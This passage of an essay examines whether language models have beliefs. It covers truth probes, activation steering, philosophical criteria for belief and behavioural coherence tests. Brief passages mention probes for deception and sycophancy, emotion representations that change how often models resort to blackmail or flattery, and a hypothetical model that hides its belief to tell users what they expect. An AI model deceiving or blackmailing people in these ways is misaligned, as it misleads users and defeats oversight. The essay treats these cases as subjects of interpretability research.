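Unlike Burns and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark intervened on their models, which were Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two labelled examples, followed by a claim about the meaning of a Spanish word that the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. The researchers added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of false claims and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average activation for false training statements would produce the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

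Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), with D₊ for true claims, D₋ for false claims and D* for false claims after the shift. The effect of the shift is

(D* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false claims TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The formula for true claims is the same, with true and false swapped.

| Training statements | Type of probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
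|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

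Directions learned from statements about cities changed the models' judgements about Spanish words. This is good evidence that the models represent something truth-like that is common to both topics and affects their answers.

The table also shows that probes with similar accuracy can have very different causal effects. The truth probes classified the Spanish claims about equally well, yet in the smaller model the mass-mean direction from the city statements had an effect of 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction only 0.13. Accuracy alone would give no reason to prefer either probe as a measure of belief.

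Successful steering shows that a direction affects the model's answer, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark trained the probe in the last row on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. On some datasets it was worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones, yet shifting activations along its direction still had an effect of 0.70 on false claims in the smaller model. They suggest that the shift may have worked because true claims in the Spanish dataset also tend to be more probable (correlation 0.95).

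Mass-mean probes are still used. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to deception and sycophancy and compares their directions with those of other probes trained on the same data.

### Negation and a second dimension

Results on negated statements suggest that one direction is not enough to capture truth. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and their negations separated along the same axis in the opposite direction. In later layers the two axes were at right angles, and later still they aligned. One explanation is that the model represents both truth and close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

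Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, in *Truth Is Universal*, describe truth as a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true statements from false ones whatever their wording, while the other separates them in an order that reverses when the statements are negated. A statement's position in the subspace is roughly (τ, τp), where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

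| Statement | General direction, τ | Direction that reverses, τp |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1 | +1 |
| The capital of France is Lyon. | −1 | −1 |
| The capital of France is not Paris. | −1 | +1 |
| The capital of France is not Lyon. | +1 | −1 |

The last column is positive for both statements that mention Paris and negative for both that mention Lyon. It could therefore record which city the model associates with the capital of France. The model needs this association before it can process "not".

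The two columns are identical for the affirmative statements, so a mass-mean probe trained on those alone has the weights (2, 2), as in the two-component example of a misleading probe. With all four statements, the mean of the true ones is (1, 0) and the mean of the false ones is (−1, 0), so the weights are (2, 0). Adding negated statements removes the weight on association. If an inert false association leaves its trace along the second direction, the trace would not affect the output of a probe trained on all four statements. This result depends on the training set being balanced and the trace lying exactly along that direction, and the trace for a particular city might not lie exactly along it.

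### Why a model would come to represent truth

A language model is trained to predict text, much of which is false. We might still expect a truth signal because, as *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues, a system often has to track the truth to achieve its other goals. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific reason in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. True statements tend to appear near true ones, and false statements near false ones, so a model that can tell whether the source has been reliable so far can better predict the next statement.

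To test this, they generated artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. Every subject has one correct attribute, g(x). Each sequence is "reliable" with probability ρ, but the model's input doesn't include this label. In a reliable sequence, both attributes are correct, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". For the other sequences, they drew both attributes at random from the set of attributes A, as in "France, Nairobi, Japan, Oslo".

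A model that ignores reliability can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

and each wrong one a probability of (1 − ρ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of attributes. In the main experiment ρ was 0.99 and |A| was 512. The cost of an outcome in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so a wrong attribute costs about 15.6 bits. A model that has noticed the mismatch between "France" and "Nairobi" knows that the next attribute is random. It can give each one a probability of 1/512, at a cost of 9 bits.

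Averaged over all sequences, the saving approaches the following value as the number of attributes grows:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the sequences are reliable and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive is small when falsehoods are rare, but it was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to distinguish reliable sequences from random ones. The model learned the correct attributes within the first 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly tell the two kinds of sequence apart. At roughly the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct second attribute after a false first one.

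The simplest version of the model computes the signal by cancellation. The subject contributes the attribute that the model has learned for it, and the observed attribute subtracts itself. The model does the same for subjects with the signs reversed. With all strengths set to 1, the sum for "France, Paris" is

−France + France + Paris − Paris = 0

and the sum for "France, Nairobi" is

−France + Kenya + Paris − Nairobi

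which has a squared length of 4. The model then divides the whole activation by its length, a step called normalisation. After a true statement there is less left over to compete with the prediction for the next subject, so that prediction is sharper. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, no linear probe can separate true from false at the first attribute without normalisation, and that one can with it.

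Under this mechanism, a weak false association would probably do little harm to a truth probe. Suppose the lookup for France returned Paris at strength 1 and Lyon at strength 0.3. Counting attributes only, the statement with Paris would leave a remainder with a squared length of 0.3² = 0.09, the one with Lyon 1² + 0.7² = 1.49, and the one with Nairobi 1² + 0.3² + 1² = 2.09. "Lyon" would look less false than "Nairobi", but "Paris" would still look truest. "Lyon" would look truer than "Paris" only if the lookup returned Lyon more strongly, and the model would then presumably answer "Lyon" too. A truth signal of this kind depends on the same lookup as the answer, so both would tend to be wrong in the same cases.

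It is less clear that large models learn their truth signals this way. The researchers looked for clustering in news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen, so this is only indirect evidence that false assertions cluster.

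Two further experiments tested the idea in more realistic settings. Small transformers trained on pairs of natural-language statements, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases, although each model learned only one type of fact. In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. The correct answer to a factual prompt was about 4.5 times less probable when the prompt followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Shifting the activations along the truth direction made the correct answer more probable again. Ravfogel and colleagues present the toy model as a proof of concept and expect that other mechanisms can also produce a truth signal.

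"Truth" in this account means agreement with the attribute that was most frequent in training. If the training data had usually given Lyon as the capital, the signal would mark "Lyon" as true. The signal could still be a belief, since beliefs can be false. The account also suggests that a truth signal probably has some use, since it develops in training because it improves prediction. But that use is to judge whether the surrounding text is reliable, which is not necessarily the same as deciding what to assert.

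### A test against four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, use evidence beyond decoding to defend the view that language models can have beliefs. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads in autoregressive models. They then assessed the results against Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed criteria for belief: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity.

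- On accuracy, the activations of large models distinguished true from false statements well.
- On use, shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour.
- On coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on datasets other than their own, the results were only moderate.
- On uniformity, probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subject areas.

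The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. But a head's output is one of many additions to the residual stream, and the others can outweigh it, so these results don't show that one head represents the model's overall verdict.

The moderate coherence is a problem for reading individual beliefs from a probe. If the scores for related statements do not fit together, a high score for one of them is weak evidence that the model believes it. The uniformity result also depends on the choice of training data. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that whether a model meets this criterion depends on the method used to find its beliefs, but they require any representation the method finds to be consistent across subject areas.

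Mendozza and Søgaard argue that their findings fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes functionalism as the view that mental states such as beliefs are defined by their roles in a larger system. The same paper notes that functionalism cannot settle whether an AI system has beliefs until someone specifies the role. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, which objects to this way of finding beliefs, describes it as choosing a set of functions that a belief should perform and concluding that a candidate representation is a belief if it performs them.

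Defining belief by only a few functions makes it easier to conclude that a model has one, but the conclusion can still be substantive. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a model that meets the conditions for a lean, functionally defined "F-belief" has a genuine mental state, even if that state lacks the richness of a human belief. On this account, the dispute over inert associations becomes a dispute over whether F includes an effect on the output.

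### What the view implies for "Lyon"

The studies above differ in what they require for something to count as a belief, and most do not define the term. The verdicts in the table are inferred from the evidence that each study treats as relevant. They concern whether an association with Lyon counts as a belief if it makes a truth probe label "The capital of France is Lyon" as true, but removing it changes none of the model's answers.

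| Study | Evidence it relies on | Is the association a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | A trained classifier labels statements correctly | Yes |
| Burns and colleagues | Probabilities are confident and consistent across "Yes" and "No" | Yes, if it meets both conditions |
| Marks and Tegmark | The probe works on new topics, and shifting activations changes the answer | Doubtful, since it has no effect |
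| Mendozza and Søgaard | All four criteria, including use | No, if use must hold for each association |

All four studies probe the truth of whole statements or answers. An attribute probe that finds Lyon at "France" would not meet even the least demanding standard in the table. Extending the view to count any decodable attribute as a belief has consequences that are hard to accept. A probe can usually find Paris at "France" too, so the model would have two incompatible beliefs about France's capital. It would also believe that the actor Rolf Thommessen is a whistleblower, because of a law firm with a similar name.

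The usual steering test is too coarse to avoid these consequences, because it assesses a direction over many statements, whereas inertness concerns one association. In the two-component example, the model uses only the first component and the probe has the weights (2, 2). Adding (2, 2) to the average false statement at (−1, −1) moves it to (1, 1), and the model's margin goes from −1 to 1. The effect is 1, the highest score for a successful intervention, even though half of the shift did nothing. A probe with the weights (2, 0) gets the same score. The test would reject only a probe such as (0, 2), which gives no weight to the component that the model uses.

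The probe with weights (2, 2) therefore passes both the accuracy and steering tests but still misreads the statement about Paris in that example. Intervening on that one activation would expose the error.

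## The view that a representation must be used to count as a belief

On a stricter view, a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it as one. For example, a model's activations may link Lyon to "capital of France", and a probe may recover that link, but the model believes Lyon is the capital only if the link helps determine what it writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein develop a version of this view for language models. They look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model combines with other information to produce its output. A candidate tag consists of a pattern in the activations and a method of decoding it, usually a probe. They judge each candidate by how well it meets four criteria.

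### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models succeed at many tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since whoever controls the data could trick a model into believing almost anything. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

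In the same discussion they consider a model that represents truth poorly and whose errors do not affect its performance. In that case, they write, "it is not worthwhile for us, as interpreters, to dub those representations 'beliefs'". This nearly applies to inert false associations, but it concerns a representation that is poor in general, whereas "Lyon" may be a single error in a scheme that gets every other capital right. It is also a claim about what is useful to interpreters, so someone who thinks a model has or lacks a belief regardless of what anyone finds useful to say could reject it.

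A probe's accuracy alone cannot show that it detects beliefs, because well-known true statements have other properties in common. Most are also easy to verify online and widely accepted in the West, and a probe might have learned to detect either property. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, for example, failed on negated statements. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein measured this failure on common facts and found that accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

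Coherence requires a probe's values for related statements to fit together. As in contrast-consistent search, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A paraphrase should score the same as the original. A probe that can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also be able to read the two joined by "and". Without coherence, it is unclear what the model believes. But many things other than belief are coherent. For example, a probe that tracked what is true in an imaginary world where Lyon is the capital of France would be coherent, but it would be wrong about the real France.

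Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subject areas. If a model represented truth in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, a researcher would need a separate method for each. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in each area would have beliefs in a sense, but nobody could read them in an area where the answers were not already known. Other features are uniform too. For example, a probe for the past tense should work on sentences about both cities and chemistry.

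To meet the use requirement, a model must tend to draw on the representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when it produces output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone who wants to save money asks whether to buy a $50 record player or a similar one for $75. The model recommends the $50 player because it is cheaper. A researcher then shifts the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, the representation was working as a belief, because the advice changed in a way that fits the representation's content.

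A model also uses many representations that are not beliefs. Changing a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are" as the next word, but a representation of grammatical number is not a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to emotion representations and finds that the use criterion has the strongest evidence, since intervening on these representations changes how often models resort to blackmail or flattery. The accuracy criterion has no direct counterpart for emotion representations, because they are neither true nor false.

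### The capital of France under the four criteria

Suppose a truth probe gives "The capital of France is Lyon" a probability of 0.85. A researcher checks the probe against each criterion and gets the following invented results.

| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Read statements about the capitals of 50 countries | Right for 49, wrong for France |
| Coherence | Read related statements about France | "The capital of France is Paris": 0.40. "France's capital is Lyon": 0.35 |
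| Uniformity | Apply the same probe to chemistry and arithmetic | Right for 93% of statements |
| Use | Remove the component that raises Lyon's score, then ask for the capital and for travel advice that depends on it | "Paris" every time, before and after |

The probe does well on accuracy and uniformity because both concern the whole set of readings, and one wrong capital hardly affects them. It fails on coherence for France because the scores for Lyon and Paris add up to 1.25, although France has only one capital, and because the paraphrase should also have scored 0.85. The association with Lyon also fails the test for use.

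Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria apply to a decoding scheme as a whole, not to each of its readings, and Mendozza and Søgaard also measure whole schemes against them. It is therefore less clear what the criteria imply about the Lyon reading. If the model tends to use the scheme, someone could argue that the reading is still a belief, much as a wrong entry in a reliable encyclopedia is still an entry.

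Comparing decoders gives a better answer. In the earlier two-component example, the probe with weights (2, 0) is at least as accurate as the one with weights (2, 2) and better meets the use criterion. The (2, 0) probe is therefore better by the criteria taken together, and its output shows no sign of a false belief about Paris.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks a more general question: when does a component of a language model represent a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular? She proposes three criteria:

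- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

The measure of information is the mutual information between the property Z and the activation h,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe with a low enough error guarantees that this quantity is above some level.

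To test whether a model uses a representation of a property, a researcher changes the activation so that probes become less certain about the property, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the model performs worse. Harding requires the change to affect every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the model's own way of decoding the information, because nobody knows how the later layers decode it and a single probe is only one guess at how they do.

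Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's criteria to their own. Her information criterion corresponds to their accuracy criterion, and her use criterion to theirs, though use is harder to test for belief because a false belief could change almost anything, whereas a plural subject should change the verb. They consider her misrepresentation criterion redundant, because any representation of truth can assign a statement the wrong value. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no equivalent in Harding's list.

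Harding's test for misrepresentation is nevertheless useful here, because it applies to one activation at a time. The researcher corrects how the activation represents the property, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged and checks whether the output improves. Correcting an inert association with Lyon does not improve the output, since the model already answers "Paris", so by this test the model does not even misrepresent the capital of France.

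### Why carrying information is not enough

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use two examples to distinguish information from belief. A dictionary carries information about the world, and tracks in the snow show which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. People can likewise learn facts from a model's internal states without those states being beliefs.

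Even a state that represents the world may not be a belief. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. In a model trained only to predict text, internal states are correct if they help with prediction. A false picture of the world would be correct by that standard if it predicted the text better, so such a model has no beliefs.

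Further training can change this if human raters reward truthful answers, because the model's internal states can then acquire truth as part of their purpose. Training on text might have the same effect if someone selected the text because it was true, but not if the text merely happens to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings reward what the raters believe rather than truth itself.

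The words "France" and "Lyon" often occur together, so a link between them helps a language model predict text and is not an error by the standard of prediction. Later training is also unlikely to make truth the standard for the link. If the link did not affect any answer that raters saw, their ratings provided no signal to strengthen or weaken it. The argument from purpose therefore also seems to imply that an inert association is not a belief, provided the link was inert during training as well.

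Hofweber and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide when norms of coherence apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is not, because no norm of rationality applies to it. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so requiring consistency of a model that only predicts such text would conflict with its task. A model trained to be truthful should be consistent, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Hofweber and colleagues would call such a model irrational if it believed both that Paris is the capital of France and that Lyon is. Herrmann and Levinstein would treat the same contradiction as a reason to doubt that the probe had found beliefs.

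To apply norms to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to measure them. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all answers that agree, as(p), and of all that disagree, ds(p). The model's credence, or degree of belief, is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If the model agrees with probability 0.60, disagrees with probability 0.15 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This measure depends only on output probabilities, so an association that doesn't affect them on these questions cannot affect any credence. But Hofweber and colleagues say that the measure will not work for models that have learned to lie, which rules it out for lie detection.

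### Two models with the same activations

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that the information a state carries depends on what happens upstream of it, and its use depends on what happens downstream. Probing relies on information, and interventions sometimes add evidence of use. A comparison of two models shows why a probe's reading cannot settle whether a state is used.

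Suppose Model A and Model B have identical weights up to layer k, so any prompt produces the same activations at that layer in both. A researcher could build such a pair by freezing the early layers and training the later ones differently. As before, the statement "The capital of France is Paris" has the activation (1, −2), and the probe has the weights (2, 2). The probe's score is −2 in both models, which means "false". Model A's later layers add the two components, get −1 and answer "false". Model B's later layers use only the first component, get 1 and answer "true". If belief requires use, Model A believes that the statement is false and Model B does not. No probe at layer k can distinguish the two models, because its input is the same in both.

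Someone who thinks that decodable information is enough for belief can reply that both models believe the statement is false, and that Model B doesn't act on this belief. The argument therefore doesn't refute the decodability view by itself, but a third case makes the view harder to hold. Suppose Model C uses the second component only to decide whether to write about silk. The same number then leads Model A to deny that Paris is the capital, has no effect in Model B, and affects the choice of topic in Model C, yet the decodability view attributes the same false belief to all three.

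Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, raise a similar worry about a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations might contain only a record of the moves so far. A probe that learned the rules during its own training could compute from this record which squares are black, even if the model never did. Researchers ruled this out by editing the activations and checking that the predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

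The problem also arises within a single model. The activation at the full stop of "The capital of France is Lyon." is the same whether the question that follows is about the statement's truth or its word count. The model may use a truth signal to answer the first question but not the second. Whether the model has a belief should not depend on the follow-up question, which is presumably why Herrmann and Levinstein require only that the model *tend* to use the representation.

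Probes are still useful. Once interventions have shown that Model A uses both components, a probe reading at layer k is good evidence of what Model A believes. It is not evidence about Model B, or about Model A after someone has retrained its later layers.

### Including the later weights in the representation

A defender of the decodability view could reply that a representation includes both the activation and the later weights that read it, and that Models A and B therefore represent different things. Chalmers's list of the facts that should determine a neural network's attitudes supports this reply, because it includes the network's structure, weights, inputs, outputs and history as well as its activations.

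Harding also supports this view by arguing that an individual activation carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, as a message in code does. The probe decodes the activation in one way, and the model's later layers decode it in another. If the later layers can't decode it as representing Lyon as the capital of France, the probe's reading depends on a way of decoding that the model doesn't have.

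The reply keeps the idea that beliefs are representations but gives up the claim that a probe at layer k alone can find them. To learn whether the later weights process "Lyon" as the capital, a researcher again has to test how they use it. But the weights exist even when no prompt has engaged them, so this broader notion of representation depends on what the later layers *would* do with the activation, even if they have never done it.

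### How much use, and in which tasks

A model can use a representation to different degrees. Let the model's margin be the first component plus a times the second, so that a measures how much the model uses the second. For the statement about Paris, the margin is 1 − 2a. If the margin is the logarithm of as(p)/ds(p), Hofweber and colleagues' formula gives a credence of σ(1 − 2a), where σ is the logistic function.

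| Weight a on the second component | Margin | Credence that the capital is Paris | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | true |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.60 | true |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.45 | false |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.27 | false |

If any shift in the probabilities counts as use, the model uses almost every decodable association. If only a different answer counts, the model uses the trace of Lyon at a weight of 0.51 but not at 0.49, although the two cases hardly differ. At a weight of 0.3, it seems more natural to say that the model has one belief about the capital and that the trace lowers its confidence from 0.73 to 0.60. On that description, the trace affects the belief in Paris without being a belief in Lyon, so a probe that reads "false" from it would still be wrong.

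Whether a representation counts as used also depends on which tasks the researcher tries. Harding defines use relative to a particular task, and Yetman objects that this explains too little. Someone's map of Toronto explains how they get between any two points in the city, not only how they make one trip. Yetman suggests that Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion would be more precise if it required a representation to play a causal role in robust behaviour related to its content, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt. Under this requirement, a model does not use "Lyon" as a belief about the capital if it only draws on it to list French cities or only writes it in response to a single contrived prompt.

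Direct questions are a poor test of whether a model uses a belief if the model may be hiding something. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceptive model as well as a truthful one, although the two behave very differently. Suppose a model believes that Lyon is the capital of France but has learned to say "Paris" because users expect it. Removing the belief would not change its answer, so the belief would look inert if tested only with direct questions. It might still affect what the model does in a task where it has no reason to hide the belief, such as planning a journey to the French capital.

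Such tasks are hard to find for a model that only holds conversations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that these models have no strong distinction between acting and speaking. When such a model contradicts itself, it is not obvious what evidence would show which statement it believes.

### Beliefs that never guide action

A false belief, like the remembered telephone number, may never affect what a person does. Someone may wrongly think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and go through life without the subject coming up. Chalmers remarks that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. If the use criterion requires a belief to actually guide behaviour, it wrongly excludes both of these beliefs.

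The obvious fix is to require only a disposition to use the representation. *AI Wellbeing* quotes a definition on which people believe something if they are disposed to act as if it were true, given suitable circumstances and their own desires and needs. Similarly, one of Yetman's conditions for representation is that the system must be *able* to use the information in a way that fits its content. A map of Toronto would not meet this condition if its owner could use it only to soak up spilled milk.

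This repair restores the belief about Sydney, which is idle because nobody asks about it. Anyone who did ask would hear "Sydney". It does not restore the one about Lyon, because the model answers "Paris" every time it is asked. Chalmers also places dormant beliefs in a network's weights and active judgements in its activations. The link to Lyon is present in the activations while the model answers the question and still has no effect, so it differs from a sleeping person's dormant belief.

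The human comparison is stronger when the prompts leave out the relevant question. If a researcher tests a model only on chemistry and removing "Lyon" changes nothing, that result is no evidence about what the model believes about France. Yetman describes a map of Toronto on which the highways are correct and everything else is wrong. The map serves a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would, but it would mislead anyone who turned off.

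Some dispositions are also too narrow to count as beliefs. A model that writes "Lyon" when a prompt mentions the Rhône and the silk trade has some disposition to treat Lyon as the capital of France. But a person who answers "Lyon" to the same leading description, and "Paris" when asked directly, does not believe that Lyon is the capital. For a latent association to count as a belief, the disposition would have to appear in ordinary circumstances, including plain questions and decisions that depend on the answer. Behaviour-based accounts start from these ordinary circumstances. For example, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to models predicts their decisions. Goldstein and Levinstein, who require dispositions to act as well as internal representations, judged in 2024 that the evidence for stable dispositions in language models was suggestive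 but not decisive.

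## The view that belief shows in behaviour across situations

The use requirement already relies on dispositions, because it concerns whether a model *tends* to draw on a representation. A third view defines belief by dispositions alone, without requiring a representation. On this view, a model believes that Lyon is the capital of France if, across a wide range of situations, it says so when asked, plans journeys to the French capital as journeys to Lyon, and draws the conclusions that follow. The model's activations help explain this behaviour, but they are not the belief itself.

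### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of people who believe there is beer in the fridge. They are disposed to say so, to look in the fridge when they want a beer, to feel surprised if they find none, and to conclude there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster of dispositions a stereotype. On this account, to believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

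The dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. Suppose Joe has beer but tells a thirsty guest that he has none. If he is lying because he is stingy, his denial doesn't count against his believing that he has beer, because he will act on that belief as soon as the guest leaves. Without some such explanation, we would naturally conclude that Joe doesn't realise the beer is there. Schwitzgebel calls deviations like the stingy lie excused, and he doubts that any explicit rule could list all the excuses.

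Some people fall between believing and not believing because they match the stereotype only partly. In Schwitzgebel's example, Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun. Schwitzgebel denies that she has a middling degree of confidence, because she would confidently assert the rule in some situations and confidently reject it in others.

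A latent association could put a model in a similar state. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 on 98 prompts and 0.01 on two that mention the Rhône and silk. The average is 0.97, which looks like slight doubt on every prompt, but the model strongly favours one city each time. A list of the prompts on which it favours each city describes its state better than the average.

The main rival description is that the model has two contradictory beliefs, held in separate fragments. Eric Mandelbaum, a representationalist whom Schwitzgebel discusses in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, goes further and holds that anyone who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it, even after rejecting it as absurd, because the mind stores the representation. Schwitzgebel replies that contradictory beliefs make sense only once we know when the person acts on each, and that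 this information is already the dispositional description.

Critics also object that dispositions describe behaviour without explaining it, whereas a stored representation could cause it. Schwitzgebel compares this objection to insisting that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E". Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, calls an account "deep" if it identifies a belief with some feature that causes the pattern. Such an account would also exclude an inert association with Lyon, which causes no such pattern.

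### Applying the account to language models

Schwitzgebel's full account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise. Most scientists and most of the public think that AI systems are not yet conscious, but Schwitzgebel expects that this consensus might soon break down. To stay neutral on the question, he proposes a substitute, "belief*", in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. A language model has the belief* that P if:

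- it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when asked directly;
- it frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, claims ignorance of it or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws the conclusions that P supports when they matter to its answer, or enters a state that makes it more likely to output them later;
- these dispositions stay fairly stable unless new evidence against P appears.

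Under the fourth condition, internal states count only through their effect on later output. An inert association with Lyon fails the first condition, and the model's consistent answer of "Paris" is good evidence that it believes the capital is Paris. In 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models generally did not meet the conditions, because they contradicted themselves and changed their answers too often. He made an exception for widely shared facts, giving the example that Paris is the capital of France.

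He argues for ignoring architecture on practical grounds. We care what our friends believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and infer. If two friends had the same dispositions but very different brains, we would want one word for what they had in common. A lie detector's designers are interested more specifically in what a model is disposed to do when nobody is checking.

### Belief as the best interpretation

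Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reaches a similar view through prediction. Someone who adopts what he calls the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his view, a system believes P if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes the belief that P. How well the stance predicts is an objective matter, even though adopting it is optional.

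Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This interpretation correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but anyone could have predicted that without it. Attributing to a model the belief that Lyon is the capital of France adds just as little if the association is inert. Suppose the model answers "Paris" to all 1,000 questions in a test. The hypothesis that it believes the capital is Paris predicts every answer, and adding a hidden belief that the capital is Lyon predicts nothing more.

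If we add 20 leading questions to which the model answers "Lyon", the simple hypothesis still predicts 98% of the 1,020 answers. An interpreter could predict the rest by adding that mentions of silk and the Rhône mislead the model, which is more accurate than attributing to it a general belief that the answer is Lyon. If the exceptions were numerous and varied, there might be no clearly best interpretation. Dennett holds that when people seem to have contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe.

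Donald Davidson also studied the nature of belief through interpretation. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he adopted the stance of a radical interpreter, who must work out a speaker's language and beliefs together from what the speaker says and the circumstances. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for Davidson, it makes no sense to ascribe a single belief without a very large number of others in the background. On this view, a belief that Lyon is the capital would require related beliefs, such as beliefs about where the French government sits. A link between two names that has no connection to such beliefs would not count as a belief.

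### Measuring beliefs from answers alone

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, applied this approach to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They treated a model's answers to direct questions as its beliefs and ignored its activations. Their test used 696 triples of statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". They asked each model whether each statement was true, for a total of 2,088 questions per model.

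Ward and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of correct answers, and coherence as how often a model that accepted the first two statements in a triple also accepted the third. Accuracy ranged from 71.0% to 91.1% and coherence from 72.6% to 88.6%. Model size did not consistently predict either.

A high coherence score is not strong evidence that a model's answers depend on one another. If all three statements are true, a model that has memorised each one separately will be perfectly coherent. Across the models, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83.

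A more informative measure of theirs is how often a model judges the first and third statements of a triple both true or both false when it accepts the middle one. If a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and its errors are unrelated, the two verdicts should match with probability a² + (1 − a)². The last column of the table gives this probability, using each model's overall accuracy as a.

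| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Verdicts match | Match expected from unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant-1.2 | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.0% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 84.7% | 89.5% | 82% |
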